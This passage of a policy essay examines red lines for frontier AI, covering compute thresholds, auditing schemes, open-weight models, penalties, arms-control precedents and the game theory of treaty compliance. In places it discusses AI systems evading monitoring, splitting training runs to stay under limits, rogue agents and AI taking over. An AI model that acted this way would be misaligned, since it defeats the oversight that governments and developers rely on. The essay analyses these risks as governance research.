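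However, developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. Ho and colleagues estimated the rate of improvement using their combined scale. They assumed that C = k log F + b, where C is a model's capability, F is the computing used to train it, k is how much extra computing helps, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single recipe. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

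If the computation needed to train a given model falls about sixfold a year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves in training, the original model would need about 32,000 chips for 90 days. Two years later, a developer could match it with about 900 chips over the same period, and these would be much easier to hide.

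The sixfold figure is very uncertain, mainly because k comes from only three families of models. Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to a factor of 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a factor of 16 to 60, based on how quickly the most efficient models reach a level that others have already achieved. It also cites an older estimate of about three.

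| Yearly gain in efficiency | Computing needed after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² |

Even the slowest rate in the table would make a fixed limit obsolete within a few years, and there is evidence that the 10²⁶ limit is already obsolete. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gives data on how the company trains its models. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

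Anthropic had supported a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs as a starting point for California's SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks relying on the higher threshold alone left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. If progress is sixfold a year, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets only about 15 months of it.

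Regulators who keep lowering the limit risk burdening smaller companies. The investor David Sacks objected in October that a draft federal bill with a limit of 10²⁵ would eventually cover much smaller companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The objection has some merit, because as computing gets cheaper, more start-ups will train models above any fixed limit, and most of those models will be well behind the frontier. A limit that also took account of tested capability or a company's revenue would exempt many of these start-ups.

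*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called Anthropic's disclosure very bad news for most proposed international agreements, because they rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure covered "most" Claude models and that the strongest might have used more, perhaps 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Nesov's reading is correct, but it may not delay the problem for long. At a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, a model that needs 3 × 10²⁶ operations today would need fewer than 10²⁶ in about seven months.

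A limit on the size of training runs also misses some of the research that makes training more efficient. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) notes that some innovations take very few operations in total but may need many chips at once. A cap on the number of chips would catch some of this work that a cap on operations would miss.

Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has suggested basing shared limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss reflects what the training achieved, so more efficient methods do not weaken the limit in the same way. But it does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes later. Kaplan's data include three Claude Sonnet models with nearly identical loss that scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability, as Radar Digital reports.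 OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss alone could lead developers to use more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks. Anthropic would combine tests of the finished model with measures of how well it can evade monitoring and how much of the research is done by AI.

### Proposals for checking an agreement

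Two rival states would want more than assurances from a company or from assessors it had invited. The most detailed plan is in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which sets out six layers of verification. One relies on the chips themselves, which could issue certificates of the work they have done. Other layers use equipment outside the chips, such as devices that tap the network between them or sensors that estimate how much computing a data centre is doing. An inspector could also re-run part of a declared training job and check that the result matches. The remaining layers depend on people, and include whistle-blower programmes.

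Several layers are better than one because each can catch what the others miss. If each of the six layers missed a violation half the time, and their failures were unrelated, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time. But the failures could well be related, because a government that controls the building, the power supply and the staff might defeat several layers at once.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, but many of the technologies needed have yet to be built or tested against determined cheating. It also focuses on projects with thousands of advanced chips, so the 900 chips in the earlier example would fall below that scale.

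*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026) proposes a method that could start sooner because it relies mainly on record-keeping. Each AI company would log everything its chips do and sort the work into categories. It would then publish the share that goes to making AI more capable, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In the paper's example, a company reduces that share from about two-thirds to a fifth and moves the freed chips to safety research and serving customers.

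This fits a limit on self-improvement better than a cap on single training runs, because it also counts small experiments. It also does not require anyone to judge how dangerous a particular model is. A company could still become more efficient within its allowance, so the limit would slow progress without stopping it. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, and say this is probably too little to prevent AI from taking over.

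A company that wanted to cheat could get around the basic version. In a supplement, Dean and Larsen (2026) list ways to do this, such as using chips outside the company or describing capability research as something else. They believe extra measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under strong pressure. If that means 6% of all the company's computing, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%.

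One proposed safeguard is to publish descriptions of, say, 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random with a probability proportional to the computing each uses. A disguised project that used a tenth of the group's computing would have about a 96% chance of appearing in the sample, but one that used a hundredth would have only a 26% chance. The method is therefore best at finding the largest disguised projects, which matter most, provided that a reader can recognise the disguise from the description.

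A crossing may be hard to recognise because safety research and capability research overlap. A better method for detecting a model's mistakes, for example, makes the model both safer and more useful. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count harmless work as capability research than count capability research as harmless. They still reject the simplest rule, which would count everything an AI company does, because it would also restrict safety research and public access to models. Their narrower definition requires the auditor to make more judgements, which gives the company more to dispute.

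Larsen and Dean say they published quickly because of the urgency and are "not very confident in any given detail". Anthropic has already moved some way towards the idea. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how it allocates its computing, how much of its research AI performs, and how well people oversee its agents. It plans to have embedded evaluators from several organisations monitor them. Even with these measures, the US and Chinese governments could not see what laboratories in the other country were doing unless both required the same records and let the other side's auditors examine them.

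### Models that anyone can download

Every method described so far relies on knowing where the model is and who runs it. Neither is known for an open-weight model, which anyone can download. A person who runs a copy on private computers keeps no logs for an inspector to check, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so monitoring large data centres would miss most copies.

Open model weights make testing easier, since groups such as METR do not need the developer's permission. But their results apply only to the version they tested. If a user retrains a copy to stop refusing harmful requests, that copy may cross a red line on behaviour that the original never crossed in testing.

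Testing such a model is most useful before its release, and the tester should assume that somebody will remove the safeguards. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI retrained them to be as dangerous as it could make them in biology and cybersecurity, then measured what they could do. METR reviewed the method. Even a careful test covers only the tools and retraining techniques available at the time. If someone finds a better technique a year later, the developer can repeat the test but cannot withdraw the copies people have already downloaded.

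## What makes states and companies comply

Detecting violations changes little if violators lose nothing by being caught. Of the seven cases, only the EU's AI Act lets a regulator fine someone specifically for crossing a red line on AI.

| Case | What it forbids | Whom it binds | How anyone would notice a crossing | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | Replacing human responsibility; social scoring; mass surveillance | Member states, voluntarily | States report on themselves | No international penalty |
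| China's bottom line | Letting AI escape human control | Companies in China; other countries only if they choose | Filings, self-assessment, spot checks | Regulators can suspend a public service, mostly over its output |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Ten practices | Companies and public bodies, except for national security | Regulators and complaints | Fines of up to 7% of turnover; withdrawal from the market |
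| Nuclear weapons and lethal force | Machine control of the decision to use nuclear weapons; no agreed ban on autonomous weapons | The United States and China, politically | No agreed method | No agreed response |
| Company thresholds | Building a model whose risks the company cannot contain | Companies that made the promise | The company's own tests; some outside assessors | The company decides |
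| Scientists' lines from Beijing (2024) | AI able to copy or improve itself, and four others | Nobody yet | Proposed registration and audits | Proposed loss of market access |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) | Ten examples, none adopted | Nobody yet | Proposed independent body | Not specified |

The texts that address the gravest dangers generally carry the weakest penalties. A company that sells a nudification app in Europe risks a fine of millions, but neither the United States nor China would owe anything for breaking the promise they made in Lima about nuclear weapons. Many countries, however, punish anyone who makes a biological weapon, with or without AI, and the EU can fine providers of the most powerful models up to 3% of worldwide turnover for neglecting their duties on systemic risk. The EU's maximum for a banned practice, such as using AI to infer employees' emotions, is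 7%, so a company could be fined more for that than for mishandling a risk of mass casualties.

Politics explains much of this pattern. A government gives up almost nothing by banning nudification, but it might give up an advantage over a rival by limiting cyber weapons or self-improving AI. A fine after an irreversible disaster comes too late, so legislators would have to penalise an earlier, reversible step, such as starting a training run without the required security.

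None of the seven cases sets a penalty for a state. If one government crosses a line, the others must decide for themselves whether to respond, as they do in most international disputes.

### Why red lines fail between states

Governments often back a red line with a threat of force or sanctions. In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, the political scientist Dan Altman (2015) argues that a challenger looks for a way to take what it wants without crossing the line and openly attacking. The government that drew the line must then accept this fait accompli or fight to reverse it. Altman found that in territorial disputes since 1918, states gained land far more often this way than by threatening an opponent into giving it up. Two-thirds of the land grabs targeted a grey area, such as an ambiguous border or an island between two countries.

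In the Berlin Blockade of 1948–49, one of Altman's case studies, each side found a move that its opponent could not block without starting a war. Soviet forces closed the roads, railways and canals to West Berlin without firing on anyone. The Western powers then flew in supplies, and Soviet forces could have stopped the aircraft only by attacking them.

Altman's work identifies four weaknesses in red lines that others can exploit. A line is arbitrary if nothing important changes where it is drawn, and imprecise if the two sides can disagree about where it is. It is incomplete if it leaves a way around, and unverifiable if nobody can establish that it has been crossed.

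Altman and Miller extended the idea to states trying to build nuclear weapons, and asked how they could exploit red lines against enriching uranium, building a bomb or testing one. Israel's warning to Iran is a good example. DW's *Political 'red lines'* describes how the Israeli prime minister drew a red line on a picture of a bomb at the UN General Assembly in September 2012. The line stood for a quantity of medium-enriched uranium. Iran kept its stockpile below that quantity, partly by converting some of it into material for reactor fuel, but installed more centrifuges, which shortened the time it would need to cross the line later.

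### Syria in 2013

President Barack Obama drew the most famous modern red line in August 2012, when he said that seeing "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons moving or being used in Syria would change his calculations. The phrase was imprecise, and Syrian forces soon tested the red line. By June 2013 the US government had concluded that they had used chemical weapons several times on a small scale, killing 100 to 150 people, and it responded by promising the rebels more help.

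On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people, or more than 1,400 by the American count. Obama prepared air strikes, but Britain's parliament voted against taking part, and Congress looked unlikely to approve them. In September the United States and Russia instead agreed on a plan under which Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and surrendered its arsenal. Ships had taken about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals out of the country by mid-2014.

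The threat of strikes helped remove far more chemical weapons than the strikes themselves would probably have destroyed, so critics are only half right when they treat it, as they usually do, as a bluff that Syria called. But the disarmament plan let Syria keep chlorine, because it has so many ordinary uses, and Syrian forces dropped it on towns from 2014. They used sarin again at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and this time the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at an air base. International investigators later found that the Syrian air force had carried out another chlorine attack, at Douma, a year after those strikes.

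*When Redlines Fail* (Altman and Powers 2022), written as Russian troops gathered on Ukraine's border, warns that an adversary can ignore a red line, leaving the government that drew it to act on its threat or back down. The paper does not recommend abandoning red lines altogether. No agreement between governments on AI contains a threat of this kind. The governments involved therefore avoid the embarrassment Obama faced over Syria, but one considering a violation has no stated consequence to fear.

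### The four tests applied to AI

The Lima sentence on nuclear weapons easily passes the first of Altman's tests, because the difference between a person and a machine making the decision is a natural boundary, not an arbitrary one. It does much worse on the other three, since the two governments never defined "control", left out the warning systems that inform the decision, and cannot check each other's command centres.

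A state could therefore automate its nuclear forces a step at a time. It might first automate the analysis of radar data, then let software rank the possible responses, and finally cut the time for human approval to a minute. Each step would have a reasonable military justification, and a rival would see no single point at which to object. Altman's theory suggests that states will exploit a line like this if they want to.

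A limit on training has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Suppose a law requires a named person to approve any AI-initiated training run of more than 10²⁵ operations. The rule is precise, and inspectors can check it reasonably well in large data centres. But it is incomplete, because an AI system could split the work into smaller runs, and the threshold is arbitrary, because nothing special happens to a model at that point.

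An arbitrary limit on AI is hard to enforce by threatening war. If a rival exceeded the limit by 5%, few leaders would bomb a data centre over it, and the rival could try 10% next. Arbitrariness matters much less in domestic law. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is also arbitrary, but drivers mostly obey it where cameras issue small, automatic fines. An arbitrary limit on AI could work the same way, provided the penalty is routine and modest enough for a regulator to impose without hesitation.

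Some moves in AI development, such as publishing the weights of a powerful model, are close to a perfect fait accompli. A company can do this in an afternoon without attacking anyone, and no government can take back the copies. A red line against releasing a dangerous model therefore has to prevent publication.

### Weapons treaties with and without inspectors

Campaigners for an AI treaty often cite arms control as a precedent. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü led the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) while it dismantled Syria's declared arsenal. The record of the main treaties partly supports their argument.

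The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union ratified it and secretly expanded a weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Two senior scientists who defected in 1989 and 1992 described the programme to Western governments. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

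The lack of inspections also hurt states that complied. Ken Alibek, the second of those defectors, wrote that he had believed the United States had a similar programme until he toured American sites in 1991. The Americans had closed theirs more than 20 years earlier but had no accepted way to prove it, so Soviet scientists could tell themselves they were only keeping up.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors, and its record is much better. By July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. The inspectors could not prevent Syria from hiding material or using chlorine. The other members imposed a mild penalty for its gas attacks on civilians, suspending its voting rights in 2021.

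The convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, but its inspectors work largely from lists of named chemicals. When a novichok nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in England in 2018, the lists did not include novichoks, although the broad ban still applied. Members had to amend the lists the following year. An AI treaty could likewise combine a lasting general prohibition with a separate list of tests that inspectors update as models change.

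Nuclear safeguards have the most demanding standard of detection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) considers 8 kilograms of plutonium roughly enough for one bomb. A state would need weeks to turn that much separated plutonium into a weapon, so the agency aims to detect its loss within about a month, before the weapon is finished. Inspectors failed to do this in Iraq, where they saw only the sites that the government had declared, and the agency gained wider powers in 1997.

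Inspectors detected North Korea's false accounting, but governments failed to stop it from building a bomb. By 1992, measurements by the International Atomic Energy Agency had shown that the country's account of its plutonium could not be right. After years of threats and negotiations, North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Withdrawal is a weakness of arms control generally. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) between the United States and the Soviet Union as perhaps the closest precedent for limits on frontier AI, because it combined detailed technical rules with sophisticated checks. In February 2021, the United States and Russia extended its eventual successor, New START, for five years. Russia suspended its participation before the five years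 were up, accusing the United States of non-compliance. An AI treaty would need to plan for such an exit, since a country that had kept its chips and engineers could resume a forbidden project within days.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The weapons treaties are good evidence that hostile governments can accept limits on something they consider vital, and even let each other's inspectors in, if both fear what would happen without them. Sceptics of an AI agreement often dispute this. Frontier AI also depends on scarce equipment in large buildings, much as a nuclear weapons programme depends on enrichment plants.

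Arms inspectors can usually measure a physical object. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned one Soviet missile but allowed another that looked similar in its canister. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from their warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites this equipment and argues that AI still lacks a comparable method, one that detects a harmful outcome in advance and that trained experts on both sides would accept. Research into the inner workings of neural networks may one day supply one, but its results are not yet conclusive enough.

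The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes slowly, while the computing needed for a given AI capability falls every year, so negotiators who set a numerical limit for AI also have to agree on how to revise it. Nerve agents have almost no commercial value, so chemical companies lost little by accepting a ban, but the AI model that could help an attacker find flaws in a power grid may be the same one that a bank uses to repair its software.

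AI models resemble pathogens more than nuclear weapons in being small, easy to copy and useful to legitimate researchers. The comparison is discouraging, because governments tried for years to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention and gave up in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that inspections would expose drug companies' secrets without catching determined cheats. AI companies have already argued that inspections would expose their secrets.

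### What a fine is worth to a company

A company weighs what it would gain from a violation against the penalty and the chance of getting caught. For a firm with an annual turnover of 10 billion (counting euros and dollars as equal), the EU's maximum fine for a banned practice would be 7% of turnover, or €700 million, which is nearly 26 days of revenue. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that the fine for a first violation of New York's RAISE Act will be at most $1 million, or 53 minutes of the firm's revenue.

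The EU's fine applies to a forbidden practice, while New York's applies to failures such as not publishing a safety framework. Still, both show how heavily each legislature is willing to penalize a company that ignores its rules. After the summer's incidents, state legislators behind three frontier AI laws warned in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) that rogue agents could endanger much of the digital infrastructure society depends on. A million-dollar fine is very small compared with damage on that scale.

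Even the European figure may not deter a company. Suppose a safety check would delay a new model that brings in €2 billion a year in sales by two weeks, at a cost of about €77 million. If regulators catch one violation in ten and always impose the maximum, the expected fine for skipping the check is €70 million under the EU's scale, so a company that cared only about money would skip it. Doubling the chance of detection would reverse that decision. Under New York's scale, skipping the check would save the company money even if it were certain to be caught.

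Regulators rarely impose the maximum fine. The EU's data protection law allows fines of up to 4% of a company's annual turnover, but the record €1.2 billion fine that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023 was about 1% of Meta's turnover.

Losing a market is a greater threat than a fine. If the firm in the example earns 30% of its revenue in the EU, an order to withdraw its products would cost it €3 billion a year, more than four times the maximum fine. Governments also have influence as customers. ICNL, a legal organisation that works on civic freedoms, proposes linking public procurement to standard safety certificates for AI, similar to those for green buildings. Companies could then gain from complying, and officials could withhold a contract without having to prove a violation.

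Penalties do not remove the pressure from competitors. In July 2026, staff from rival AI companies jointly asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI (Fortune, 2026). Their statement describes every company and country as "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally (Communicate Online, *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). A law that binds all the companies in a country would relieve some of this pressure, since each would know that its domestic rivals had to wait too.

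A limit enforced by one country would not restrain its foreign rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports fears among American laboratories and policymakers that slowing down alone would give China the lead. Roughly 40% of the stock market is also tied to expectations about AI, so a government that enforced a strict limit might have to accept a fall in its citizens' savings in return for a safety benefit that a rival could cancel.

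### When two rivals keep an agreement

Game theory can show when restraint is worthwhile. Suppose two countries agree to limit frontier AI, and each decides every year whether to comply. If both comply, each gets 3 points. If neither does, each gets 1. If one cheats while the other complies, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0.

In any single year, a country gets more by cheating than by complying, whether the other country complies (5 points instead of 3) or cheats (1 instead of 0). Over many years, the threat of losing the agreement can make complying the better choice. Suppose that once a country detects cheating, both stop complying for good. Each country's choice then depends on its discount factor, d, which is the value it places today on a point it will receive next year. A government with d = 0.9 values next year's point at 0.9 of a point today.

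In this example, a state receives a payoff of 3 in each year that it complies, 5 in the year that it cheats, and 1 in every year after the other side detects the cheating. The state values a payoff next year at d times the same payoff this year. Complying forever is therefore worth 3 + 3d + 3d² and so on, or 3/(1 − d), while cheating that is detected after one year is worth 5 + d/(1 − d). Complying is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, so d must be at least 0.5. Most governments probably value next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's.

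If detection takes three years, the cheater collects 5 points three times before the agreement collapses. The condition becomes d³ ≥ 0.5, so the discount factor d must be at least about 0.79. A leader who cares only about results in office, and who has a one-in-four chance of leaving each year, has a discount factor of no more than 0.75. That leader would keep an agreement if cheating were detected within a year, but break it if detection took three. Moscow took 17 years to admit its biological weapons programme, and a delay that long would require a discount factor of 0.96.

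Faster detection can make an agreement work between governments that don't trust each other or plan far ahead. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly argues that states may refuse to limit themselves if they cannot trust that others are doing the same.

Permanently ending an agreement is an unrealistic punishment for cheating, and a dangerous one if the evidence is unreliable. If inspectors have a 10% chance each year of wrongly reporting cheating, an agreement that ends at the first report has only a 59% chance of lasting five years, even if both sides comply. Real treaties usually begin with consultations and limited responses, which make mistakes less likely to destroy the agreement but also reduce the penalty for cheating.

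### The problem of a decisive lead

Most importantly, this model omits the possibility that a cheater might win. The threat of losing cooperation deters cheating only if the cheater will still need cooperation later. A country that secretly built much more capable AI might gain such a military or economic advantage that its rival could no longer punish it.

To include this possibility in the model, let w be the chance that a cheater has gained a decisive lead by the time the other side detects it, in which case it receives 5 points every year from then on. With a three-year delay, compliance now requires d³ × (1 − w) ≥ 0.5. If w is 20%, d must be at least about 0.85. If w reaches 50%, no government is patient enough, because even one that valued the distant future as highly as the present would do no better by complying.

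The strongest reason to doubt that weapons treaties are a reliable guide to AI is that a hidden AI project might be far more valuable than a few hidden warheads. A few warheads would not have let Moscow or Washington dictate terms to the other, so both could tolerate some uncertainty about compliance. Verification of an AI agreement therefore has to catch a cheater before its lead becomes decisive, much as the IAEA tries to detect diverted plutonium before it can be made into a bomb.

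Slowing a secret project helps in the same way. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends that verification and enforcement make violations several orders of magnitude harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. A 90-day run would then take about 25 years. Few governments would expect to keep the project secret, or to keep their lead, for that long.

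The model also leaves out the danger of AI to the country that builds it. Suppose that cheating carries a chance of losing control of the resulting system, a disaster worth minus 20 points. Once that chance exceeds 10%, cheating alone is worth less than 3 points, and each country does best to comply as long as the other does. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) concludes that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. This is right if leaders on both sides believe the danger is that large. If one of them thinks the chance of disaster is 1%, that side has a reason to cheat again. Scientific work that persuades both governments of the danger could therefore do as much for compliance as a new inspection method.

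*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states build AI agents that carry out instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. This would limit what governments are able to do, because such an agent would refuse an official's order to start a forbidden project. This could be a useful commitment, but a government could keep a second set of agents without the restriction, so its rival would also have to verify which agents it was using.

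### Law and norms that already exist

International lawyers can act before governments agree on a treaty. Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that the technology leaders' warnings of September 2026 require urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Harold Hongju Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and other experts formed the Oxford Process, which publishes short statements on how existing international law applies to cyber operations. According to Harvard Law School, more than 100 leading specialists signed each statement, on subjects including health care and elections, and the group plans to turn to AI. According to an article in the online journal Just Security, the statement on elections holds that international law already forbids using digital means to undermine a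 vote. The article urges states to cite that law when they object to interference.

The same approach could give some AI red lines a legal basis without new negotiations. Another Just Security article points out that international law is technology-neutral, so its rules apply to AI as they do to older tools. One long-standing rule forbids states from knowingly letting their territory be used to violate other states' rights. If an American company's AI agents repeatedly broke into banks in Barbados, and the US government knew and did nothing, Barbados could argue that the United States had breached that rule. But it would have trouble enforcing the claim. Governments disagree about how far the rule applies in cyberspace, and the United States withdrew its general consent to be sued at the International Court of Justice in the 1980s.

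Non-binding norms can also change conduct. BIICL, a British institute for international law, argues that such texts have considerable influence despite lacking direct enforcement, are flexible enough to keep up with technology, and are likely to shape later regulation. AI companies' safety frameworks, for example, began as voluntary documents. The Seoul commitments made them an expectation, and California then made publishing one a legal duty. But commitments can be lost when norms become law, and California's law left out the promise not to build an uncontrollable model.

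Nuclear testing is a better precedent for restraint. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests never entered into force, because several of the states required to ratify it have not done so. Yet from 1999 to 2025 North Korea was the only country known to have tested a nuclear weapon. Other nuclear powers held back partly because a test would have brought condemnation and given their rivals an excuse to resume testing. Seismic stations around the world would also have recorded the explosion within minutes.

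An AI norm is likely to hold best where violations are public. If governments agreed that nobody should release the weights of a model that gives expert help with biological weapons, any laboratory could download a suspect model and test it, and the developer's name would be on the release. If a company broke a norm against self-improving AI internally, outsiders would have no such evidence.
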